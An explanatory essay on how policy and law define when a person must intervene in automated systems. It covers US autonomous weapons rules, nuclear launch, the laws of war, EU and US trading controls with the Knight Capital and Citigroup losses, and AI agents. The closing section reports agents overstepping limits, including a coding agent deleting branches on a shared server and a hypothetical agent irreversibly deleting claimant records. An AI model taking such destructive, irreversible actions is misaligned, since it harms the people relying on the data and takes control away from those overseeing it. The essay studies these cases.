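Some weapons are exempt from the start. The most important exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", those that arrive very fast or in very large numbers. These weapons may select only materiel targets, such as incoming missiles. One example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun the US Navy has used on ships since 1980. A human normally controls it directly, but if more threats approach than a person can follow, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode, and that one decision covers every shot until someone switches it back.

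The exception applies where approving each shot would be hardest, so these weapons may need neither individual approval nor the extra review. A reasonable case for the exception is that the weapons defend a limited area, have a long record, and still go through ordinary testing and legal review. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, considers those checks sufficient. But the computer may misclassify a crewed aircraft as a missile, as happened in 2003.

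The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons, and the last exclusion may become the most important. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that software that assigns targets to many drones can do what the directive calls selecting and engaging. It therefore recommends that the definition of an autonomous weapon cover this software as well as the drone. At present, a program can find and rank targets without making the weapon autonomous, as long as an operator keeps control over the selection. This is true even if the operator approves each target by always taking the first one on the list, which leaves most of the choosing to the software.

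### Officials' statements about the loop

Pentagon officials have described the directive as much stricter than it is. *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the news site NOTUS, quotes one as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The text contains no such requirement, and Horowitz points out that those words were left out intentionally. An earlier CSIS analysis, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, found no such requirement in the 2012 version either.

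On a charitable reading, a human is "in the loop" if a commander authorised the mission and remains responsible for it. Horowitz agrees that somebody always authorises the use of force. He gives the example of a future missile that a pilot launches in an area without radio contact. The missile switches on its sensor, searches for an enemy aircraft and destroys it, and nobody can override it after launch. In Horowitz's view, the commander and the pilot have both exercised human judgement.

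Under Human Rights Watch's definition, however, that missile has no human in the loop, because it selects its target without a human command. Someone hearing the official's statement would probably imagine a person approving the target. For this reason, Horowitz would replace the loop language with talk of human responsibility, which is more accurate but even less specific about when a person acts.

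His missile may also conflict with the department's ethical principles, which the directive incorporates. They require the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". If this applies to each missile in flight, the department could not field one that does not respond to commands after launch. If it applies to the type of weapon, the department complies as long as it can stop launching more of them. Only the second reading fits existing homing missiles, but it does not protect people from a missile already in flight.

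### The revision that NSPM-11 ordered

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It requires the Secretary of War (the defense secretary) to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. No public report of a new text had appeared by early December, so the 2023 version still seems to be in force.

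The memorandum gives few clues about how the timing might change. It says AI systems should respect the chain of command, and it calls for "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This definition again doesn't specify when a person must act, and the memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment". It is more definite about who may not intervene, as it requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which soldiers depend. A supplier that discovered a dangerous fault would therefore have to persuade the military to stop the system.

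The Secretary must also review the directive every year, which could help the rules keep up with the technology. The review could also remove any requirement for a human decision within a year, because the directive is department policy and changing it requires no vote in Congress.

### What the Senate bill would add

Congress could make some of these requirements harder to remove. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill (S. 4784, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*). According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the senior review into law. Human operators would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, and the weapons would need methods to intervene or terminate and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The weapons would also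 have to record how they selected targets, and the military would track failures and near misses in a central database.

These provisions go further than the directive in requiring that people be able to intervene during an attack, but not in requiring approval beforehand. At present, only operator-supervised weapons must let someone end an engagement. If the bill extended this to every autonomous weapon for its whole flight, Horowitz's missile would be illegal. The military would presumably argue that a way to terminate before launch is enough. The committee also wants the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology. NOTUS reports that the bill does not explain in detail what human judgement would involve.

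The bill had not become law by mid-October. The full House of Representatives had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers must agree on a single text before the president can sign it, and they often change or drop provisions in the process.

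### Nuclear launch

The rules are strictest for nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. In a defence law of December 2024, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out those decisions. Under these rules, no missile is launched if the president does nothing.

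The Senate bill would turn part of this into a prohibition by barring the use of AI and autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. The bill is also narrower than the 2022 policy, which covered the information on which a president decides as well. Under the bill, an AI system could detect an apparent attack and recommend a response, as long as it did not make the decision.

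A ban on machine decisions does not give the human more time to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in less than 15 minutes, and part of that would be spent detecting it, identifying it and calling the president. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to assess the report. He judged that it was a false alarm, partly for a reason that did not come from the system: he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles.

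### The duty to call off an attack

The law of armed conflict governs all these weapons, whatever a country's own policy. Allied armies word their policies differently. Britain, for example, asks for "context-appropriate human involvement". According to The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, the policies all rest on the same body of law.

The most relevant rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Before an attack, those who plan or decide on it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Under Article 57(2)(b), they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International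 Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack as customary law, which binds all states.

This duty requires intervention during the attack, but only once the problem becomes apparent. The article does not specify to whom. If nobody is watching, an ambulance may drive up to the target without triggering the duty. The AI Act's duty to suspend a risky system has the same weakness.

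Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition at 14:00 against a vehicle depot, and it is due to strike at 15:10. At 14:40 a convoy of ambulances stops there. With a video link, the operator notices the convoy after five minutes, takes five more to be sure and one to send the abort command, which leaves 19 minutes to spare. Without a link, nobody on the attacking side learns of the convoy, and the strike goes ahead.

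Some lawyers would reply that a force can't escape the duty by choosing not to monitor an attack. Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians, and losing the ability to abort for more than an hour seems hard to reconcile with that if a video link was available. But the duty can't require every munition to be recallable, because nobody can recall an artillery shell. The two cases differ in how long the decision has to remain valid. A shell lands within a minute or two of the order to fire, so the facts have little time to change.

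### Mines that switch themselves off

An older treaty, the 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines, sets a time limit for loss of control. It prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must do so once they have missed their target. Because the weapons must become harmless without human action, these rules work even if the crew that laid the mine is dead.

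A later protocol on land mines uses the same method with longer periods. Of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery, at most 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The protocol belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states now discuss autonomous weapons.

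A time limit like the Hague one-hour limit for floating mines would be easy to write for a loitering munition. For example, the munition could be required to disarm within 10 minutes of losing contact. This would be much easier to verify than "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it would not replace approval. A floating mine that sank a neutral ship's lifeboat in minute 50 would not violate the Hague limit, and a munition could hit the wrong vehicle before its own limit expired.

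In 2021 the ICRC recommended a new treaty that would require human supervision of autonomous weapons, but not human approval of each attack. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, as well as those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships. Users would have to limit how long, where and on what scale these weapons operate, and ensure supervision with "timely intervention and deactivation". "Timely" implies that the operator can act before the harm, but the ICRC doesn't specify a number of seconds or minutes.

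### The Patriot cases of 2003

Two accidents involving the Patriot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show what approval can and can't prevent. The Patriot is an American air defence system whose computer classifies approaching objects and can fire interceptors with or without an operator's order.

On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. According to the British board of inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they chose to fire. A person therefore approved this attack immediately before it happened.

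The inquiry traced the crew's mistake to several earlier ones. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the crew's training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. Their communications equipment was still in transit, so they knew too little about which friendly aircraft were nearby. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the object had been a missile.

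On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, a battery's screen showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready" in case the crew needed to fire. But the system was in an automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready, it fired without anyone ordering the shot.

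A rule that a person must approve every attack would have changed only the second case. Even then, it might not have saved White, because a crew that believed the screen would probably have fired. Automation bias may have contributed to both accidents, but the crews also had little other information. Petrov could compare the warning with what he knew about a real attack, whereas the battery that shot down the Tornado could hardly check the computer's classification.

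Friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, which made false alarms likely. In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles. If every flight had passed one battery and the computer had mistaken only one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Almost a third of the crew's decisions would have been about friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, although operators had already been involved in the Tornado case.

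Today's directive would probably have exempted the Patriot's automatic mode from senior review, because the system defended installations against fast attacks under an operator's supervision. The Tornado and the F/A-18 that it hit by mistake were crewed aircraft, but the exception depends on how the military intends to use a weapon.

### Whether every strike needs approval

Those who want a person to approve every strike argue that a decision made earlier can't account for what the weapon finds. A commander who authorises attacks on rocket launchers in a certain area hasn't judged whether children are standing next to one of them. A later review also can't undo a death. Senator Ruben Gallego raised a political objection too, telling NOTUS that removing people from decisions about killing makes it easier to kill and to go to war.

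Horowitz answers that ordinary weapons don't meet the standard of approval for every strike either. The crew that fires a radar-guided missile can't supervise it to the end, yet few people say that the missile lacks human control. Approval also requires a link to an operator, which CSIS researchers call the shared critical weakness of today's drones because jamming, terrain or distance can cut it. An army whose drones all wait for approval could lose them as soon as the enemy starts jamming. Defenders of autonomy add that some attacks come too fast for a person to approve each response. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute, one operator has an average of three seconds for each.

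The argument from speed is sound for missile defence but weaker for planned attacks. NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's Claude model helped to orchestrate 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, or one every 86 seconds. If an officer spent 10 minutes reviewing each attack, the reviews would take about 167 hours in total. Keeping seven officers on duty throughout the 24 hours would cover that, and seven is a small number for a large military operation. Planners can also add reviewers before a war, but a ship under attack can't find more operators within a minute.

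Those 10 minutes would help only if the officers had separate information to check the target against. Early in the same war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. An officer who checked the target against the same database would have approved it. The caseworker who checks a stopped benefit payment only against the employer's wage record makes the same mistake. A recent photograph of the school might have shown the error, and someone could have requested it hours before the attack.

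Judgement before launch can therefore be as good as approval of the strike, or better, if the facts are unlikely to change in between. An enemy warship on the open sea will still be a warship in an hour. Horowitz similarly writes that autonomous weapons are easier to justify in "cleaner" environments, and he expects an autonomous tank to need a large degree of human oversight. In a town, a decision made an hour earlier may be worthless by the time the weapon strikes. The case for approving each strike is strongest there, and the unlimited search time the directive allows is hardest to defend.

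### The Geneva talks

States had a chance to settle the question internationally in November 2026, at the CCW's review conference in Geneva. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had called in 2023 for a treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. The conference ran from 16 to 20 November (Travers, 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*) and continued into the early hours of the 21st. The convention has 128 states parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). International forums have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress.

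Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority of states initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. But the conference decides by consensus, so any state can block a text. At about 2 a.m. on the last night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by 3:30 a.m. The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

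That instrument may never be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that the agreement leaves this open, and attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The mandate does not settle whether a person must approve an attack, supervise it or only launch the weapon. Løvold, who works for the advocacy group Lex International, concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Other governments did so for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, in treaties that neither the United States nor Russia has joined.

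## When must a person step in under the rules for automated trading?

EU and US rules rarely require a person to approve an order before a trading program sends it. Instead, software must block orders that exceed limits people set in advance. Staff must also watch the trading as it happens and review it afterwards. EU rules give the software five seconds to raise an alert but set no deadline for the person who receives it to respond. The tightest deadline for people comes after an erroneous trade, when a US broker usually has 30 minutes to ask the exchange to cancel it.

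In EU law, trading is algorithmic if a computer decides at least one feature of an order, such as its price, timing or size, with limited or no human intervention. At many firms, a trader still has to authorise orders before they go out. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, concludes in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that such trading is still algorithmic, because the computer has determined part of the order. A firm therefore can't avoid the required controls by having a trader authorise each order.

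### Limits instead of approval

The main rules for trading firms are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK kept in its own law after Brexit.

| Control | Who or what acts | Time limit | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorising an algorithm (Article 5) | A person whom senior management designates | Before first use or a substantial update | The algorithm stays out of use |
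| Price, value, volume and message limits (Article 15) | Software | Before each order | The blocked order never reaches the market |
| Limit on repeated executions (Article 15) | Software switches the system off, and a designated employee switches it on again | After a preset number of repetitions | The system stays off |
| Live monitoring (Article 16) | The trader and independent risk staff | Alert within five seconds, action "as soon as possible" | The algorithm may keep trading |
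| Cancelling open orders (Article 12) | The firm | Immediate effect, but no deadline for the decision | The orders stay open |
| Post-trade controls (Article 17) | The trader and risk staff | Continuous, with no deadline for action | The algorithm may keep trading |
| Surveillance for market manipulation (Article 13) | Monitoring and compliance staff | Alerts on the next trading day | The trades stand |

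Before an order is sent, people control it mostly through limits they have already set on size and price. If a firm caps orders at €1 million and its program tries to buy shares for €5 million, the software blocks the order without asking anyone. An order for €900,000 at a normal price goes through, even if a trader would have seen at once that it made no sense.

A program can also do great damage with many small orders, so Article 15 requires a limit on repetition. After a set number of executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee re-enables it. It therefore stays off if that employee is away, whereas most oversight rules let a system keep running by default in its overseer's absence. But the firm chooses the number of executions, so a high limit could make the protection worthless.

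A person must approve an individual order only when software has blocked it and the firm still wants to send it. The risk management function must then verify the order, and a designated individual must authorise it. The firm may override a block only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The regulation sets no deadline for either step, so the order stays blocked until both are complete.

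### Five seconds for the alert

While an algorithm is trading, both its trader and an independent risk function must monitor it in real time. The risk staff must not be under the trader's authority and must be able to challenge the trader. Alerts must appear within five seconds of unexpected trading. Staff must then respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must have a process for remedial action "as soon as possible".

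The European Commission explains in the regulation's recitals that "as soon as possible" takes account of a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure. A small firm could therefore argue that it need not pay for as many monitoring staff as a large bank, even if it responds more slowly. The regulation gives no figure that a supervisor could cite if they thought a four-minute response was too slow.

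There are reasons not to set a deadline for responding to an alert. An alert may call for a phone call, a lower limit or a complete shutdown, which take different amounts of time. A strict deadline might also push staff to switch off algorithms that are working properly. Sudden withdrawal can unsettle a market that relied on the firm's orders, so the regulation requires firms to be able to shut down without creating disorderly trading conditions. It could still have required each firm to set and test its own maximum response time for each kind of alert. Firms already need a policy on when to use their "kill functionality", the ability to cancel open orders in an emergency.

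This kill functionality lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, but it does not undo completed trades. If a program has mistakenly bought shares for €10 million and has orders open for another €40 million, the firm can cancel the €40 million but still owns the €10 million of shares, which it may have to sell at a loss. An order therefore becomes much harder to undo once another trader accepts it.

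After-the-fact review is slower. A firm's surveillance system must check for signs of market manipulation, such as orders that a trader places only to mislead others and then cancels. It must be able to produce alerts at the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process is partly manual. Compliance staff assess suspicious activity and may have to report it to the authorities, but by then the people misled by the orders have already traded.

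### What exchanges must do themselves

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) places matching duties on exchanges and similar trading venues. Venues must automatically reject orders beyond set price, value and volume limits, so an order that passes a faulty check at the firm is checked again at the exchange. They must also have mechanisms that automatically halt or constrain trading, and keep them running throughout trading hours. Staff must have procedures for manually overriding the settings when orderly trading requires it, and for authorising an order above the limits at a member's request.

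An exchange's real-time alerts have the same five-second limit. The reason given in the recitals is that alerts must be as close to instantaneous as technically possible to be effective. When monitoring reveals a problem in the trading system, exchange staff must act "as soon as reasonably possible". The regulation is more exact about resuming trading, which exchanges must plan to do within about two hours of a disruptive incident.

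An exchange must also be able to cancel a firm's open orders. It can do this when the firm cannot delete them itself for technical reasons and asks the exchange to do so, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. Asking the exchange to cancel orders gives the firm a second way to stop a faulty program, although staff lose time if they try their own controls first and then have to phone the exchange.

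### US rules: access controls and pauses

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an SEC enforcement order, describes the rule's requirements. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also prevent duplicate orders and orders whose price or size indicates an error. The broker must review the system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

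This rule does not require anyone to approve individual orders either. It is meant to stop bad orders before they enter the market, and a person watching completed trades can't do that. The SEC found Knight in breach partly because it had relied on such a person.

US exchanges also pause trading when prices move too fast. Since 2013, price bands have prevented shares from trading too far from their average price over the past five minutes. For most of the day, the bands are 5 per cent above and below that average for the largest companies, and 10 per cent for most others. If the best price on offer reaches the edge of a band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. No person has to trigger the pause, and the exchange normally reopens trading through an auction.

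The whole market halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7 or 13 per cent below its previous close before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The 7 per cent halt took effect four times in March 2020.

These pauses give people time to act but don't require them to. A trader with a faulty program could find the error during a five-minute pause and cancel the remaining orders. If the trader does nothing, the pause ends and the program may resume. Price bands also don't respond to volume itself, so a program that buys far too many shares at nearly normal prices may never trigger a pause.

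### How cancelling trades undoes harm

An institution can undo a trade, but not a missile strike or an insulin dose. If an exchange cancels a "clearly erroneous" trade, the buyer returns the shares and the seller returns the money.

Under US exchange rules, a broker generally has 30 minutes from the trade to request a review. An exchange official normally decides within another 30 minutes, and at the latest before regular trading starts the next day. Exchanges can also act without a request. For regular trading hours, the usual thresholds were 10 per cent from the reference price for shares up to $25, 5 per cent for shares between $25 and $50, and 3 per cent for shares above $50. Since 2022, exchanges have generally let trades in regular hours stand if they fell within the price bands. Automatic limits applied before a trade have thus replaced much of the later human review, and brokers can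 be more certain that their trades will stand.

Cancellation doesn't help everyone. Suppose another firm's faulty program pushes a large company's share price from $100 to $96 for a few minutes, and an investor sells 1,000 shares at $96. The trade stands because the price was within the 5 per cent band, and the investor has lost $4,000 when the price recovers.

Canceling a trade can even harm someone who has already acted on it. Suppose that at 8 a.m., before regular hours, a trader buys 1,000 shares at $60 from a faulty program and sells them a minute later for $98. The exchange cancels the purchase because $60 is far from the normal price of $100, but the sale at $98 stands. The trader now owes 1,000 shares that they no longer have and must buy them for $100 each. They expected a profit of $38,000 but lose $2,000 instead. A short time limit for canceling is a good idea because it leaves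 less time for people to make other trades that depend on the mistaken one.

The EU regulation on trading venues sets no common period for asking a venue to cancel a trade. Venues must be able to cancel trades when their own trading systems or volatility controls malfunction. They must also publish a cancellation policy that covers timing, procedures and disputes. A firm that trades on 10 European exchanges may therefore have to know 10 policies before its program malfunctions.

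### Knight Capital: $10 million a minute

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10 per cent of trading in listed US shares. In late July 2012 it set out to install new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched that function on. Knight had also moved the code that stopped the function once it had filled a customer's order.

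On 1 August the eighth server received 212 small customer orders and kept sending new orders to fill them. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short. It lost more than $460 million.

The average cost of delay follows from the SEC's figures:

- One minute cost 460 ÷ 45, or about $10.2 million.
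- One second cost about $170,000, so an alert that took five seconds would have arrived after a loss of about $850,000.
- An alert followed by one minute of deliberation would have cost about $11.1 million, before anyone had touched the controls.

These are averages, and Knight suffered part of the loss afterwards, when it had to get rid of the shares. But they show why there is no single deadline here for meeting the condition that a person must detect, judge and act before the harm occurs. The program did some harm in the first second and more in each second after that. At the average rate, it made about 7,400 trades in the five seconds that EU law now allows for an alert.

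A firm in this position should usually stop first and investigate afterwards. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs $1 million in lost business, while each minute of a real fault costs $10.2 million. If the chance that the fault is real exceeds about 9 per cent, stopping at once is cheaper than investigating for one minute. Staff can't work this out during a crisis, so the firm has to give them the rule beforehand. Knight had no procedures to guide its staff, and the SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

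Instead, they looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly. The old function then started on those servers too and increased the losses, so making this decision faster would not have helped.

When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit was not connected to any automatic control, and the monitoring screen didn't display it, so staff had to know the figure. The screen also gave no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute. At that rate, they would have passed $2 million in about 0.8 seconds, too quickly for any person to act. An automatic block at that point might have kept the loss in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

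Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it cost anything. But Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. A second technician checking the installation could also have caught the missing server days earlier.

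Knight's trading also changed the prices other investors got, some for the worse and some for the better. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, those at least 30 per cent away from the opening price, so most losses stood, both Knight's and other investors'. A 30-minute limit can also expire before such an event is over. For a trade at 9:31, it ran out at 10:01, when Knight's program was still trading.

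Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. At the average rate of its losses that day, Knight lost that much in about 70 seconds. The losses were a much stronger reason than the penalty for other brokers to improve their controls.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings and one click

Nobody at Knight had a chance to approve the faulty orders. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business had several chances to stop a mistaken order, but clicked through them. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority describes the events almost second by second.

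The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. They typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for the value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. A data feed was down, so the system used a price of minus 1 for each unit. The field the trader checked therefore displayed minus 58 million, which was the number they expected for a sale. Other fields gave the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

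At 8:56 a.m., a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK's banking supervisor, 65 of the warnings were "hard" blocks, which a trader could not override. The rest were "soft" blocks, which a trader could dismiss all at once without reading them. The trader dismissed the soft blocks, including the only one on the basket's total value, which couldn't calculate that value because of the missing data.

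The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the basket. A final window then showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm them. The trader approved this particular trade in advance, with accurate information on the screen, but the approval step completely failed to catch the error. The trader believed the amount was right, and the earlier check had seemed to confirm it.

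A simple automatic limit would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The bank did not introduce the block in London until 11 days after the incident.

The trading software began to sell at 8:56:40. Within six seconds it had generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders. But the team that normally watched these alerts was on leave and had handed its job to another desk six minutes before the error. That desk phoned colleagues and checked news services to find out why the market was falling, but did not connect the fall to the alerts on its own system. A separate risk team received only a fraction of the alerts. It emailed the desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

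At 9:07 the trader finally noticed a position that made no sense, and after several attempts they cancelled the order at 9:10:30. By then the software had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million for each minute of trading. At the average rate, about $350 million of the sales took place in the three and a half minutes it took the trader to cancel the order after noticing the problem. If the monitoring desk had cancelled everything one minute after the last of the 284 alerts, total sales would have been about $110 million.

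The damage could have been far greater if the software had not been designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day. When the trader cancelled, it had sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion it had received, and other automatic controls had suspended 242 of the 284 orders. Because the program traded slowly, most of the orders could still be cancelled, whereas at Knight the trades were complete almost as soon as the server sent the orders. A firm can therefore give its staff more time to step in by making the program trade more slowly.

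The FCA and the PRA fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million. They criticised the weak blocks, the warning window and the poor monitoring. The fines covered more than the trader's mistake, because the PRA had repeatedly warned the bank about its trading controls from 2018.

### Revisions since 2025

The crash of May 2022 led ESMA and national regulators to review trading firms' automatic limits, and the results shaped ESMA's briefing of February 2026. The briefing isn't binding, but national supervisors can use it when they inspect firms. It makes hard blocks the norm. A trader should not be able to override one, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm has thoroughly reviewed the limit. A trader also should not be able to get round a block by splitting the order into smaller ones.

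ESMA recommends that traders should have to take an active step to dismiss a soft block, such as entering the order again. That is better than a button that clears hundreds of warnings, but a trader who is sure of the number may type it into the same wrong box a second time. ESMA also suggests that several soft blocks in a row should alert the monitoring staff. This seems more useful here, because the monitoring staff didn't enter the order and have less reason to believe it is correct.

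ESMA also expects software to compare the small orders a program sends with the total the customer asked for. This check would stop a loop like Knight's. The SEC noted in 2013 that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its system with those entering it.

In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined 10 firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate automatic pre-trade limits, and the weaknesses mostly involved people. Some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for the limits, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how they worked. At some firms, a few employees had to handle large numbers of alerts about possible market abuse. The review created no new requirements, so British firms still have no fixed deadline for answering an alert.

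Pending reforms are unlikely to change that. The FCA has proposed moving the UK version of the rules for trading venues into its own handbook, with a final decision due in the first half of 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*. In the United States, the SEC proposed in June 2026 to repeal two rules on how exchanges treat each other's prices. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) reports that the market access rule would change only to remove references to the repealed provisions. On 5 August 2026 the SEC again extended an automatic limit, approving temporary price bands for overnight trading, when fewer people are likely to be at their desks.

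More advanced AI could make the limits harder to set. ESMA notes that some firms use machine learning, including generative AI, to produce the signals their trading programs act on, often without human intervention. It wants firms to consider the full range of signals such a system might produce when they set their limits. AI used for trading is not currently on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 does not require human oversight of it. The trading rules are already stricter than Article 14 in one respect, because they require staff to monitor the program whenever it is sending orders.

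## What do oversight rules require of AI agents that act in many steps?

Legislators wrote most binding oversight rules for systems that produce one result at a time, so it is unclear whether a person must oversee an AI agent as a whole or each of its actions. Official guidance on agents is more specific. Singapore and a group of five other countries recommend that a person approve actions that are hard to reverse or have a high impact before the agent takes them, but companies don't have to follow this guidance.

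An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal a person has set. It acts through "tools", such as access to an email account, a company's files or a payment service. Trading rules can require a check on every order, but an agent's work has no equally obvious unit to check, since a single instruction can lead to hundreds of actions.

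### No single decision to approve

Suppose the welfare agency tells an agent to "clean up" its database of 200,000 claimants by removing duplicate records. The agent takes 400 steps.

| Step | What the agent does | Can the agency undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | Reads records | There is nothing to undo |
| 12 | Writes a rule that records with the same name and date of birth are duplicates | Yes, by changing the rule |
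| 13–398 | Compares records and lists 6,000 as duplicates | Yes, by discarding the list |
| 399 | Deletes the 6,000 records | Only from a backup |
| 400 | Sends the shorter list of claimants to the payment provider | Only if the provider hasn't acted on it |

Of the 6,000 records, 300 belong to people who share a name and date of birth with another claimant. The agent makes its mistake at step 12. That step changes nothing in the database, and a reviewer would probably approve it. The harm begins 387 steps later, and after step 400 it spreads to a computer that the agency doesn't control. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a similar example in which an agent invents an inventory figure and later steps order far too much or too little.

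A vague instruction can also end in an irreversible action. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes a case adapted from its internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

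### The agent as a whole or each action?

The AI Act has no separate oversight rule for agents, so Article 14 will cover an agent only if its use is high-risk. That would probably include an agent that stops benefits, but not one that tidies a software company's files. When Article 14 applies, it can be read in two ways, and *Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 debate on the European Commission's Futurium forum, includes both readings. The participants do not speak for the Commission.

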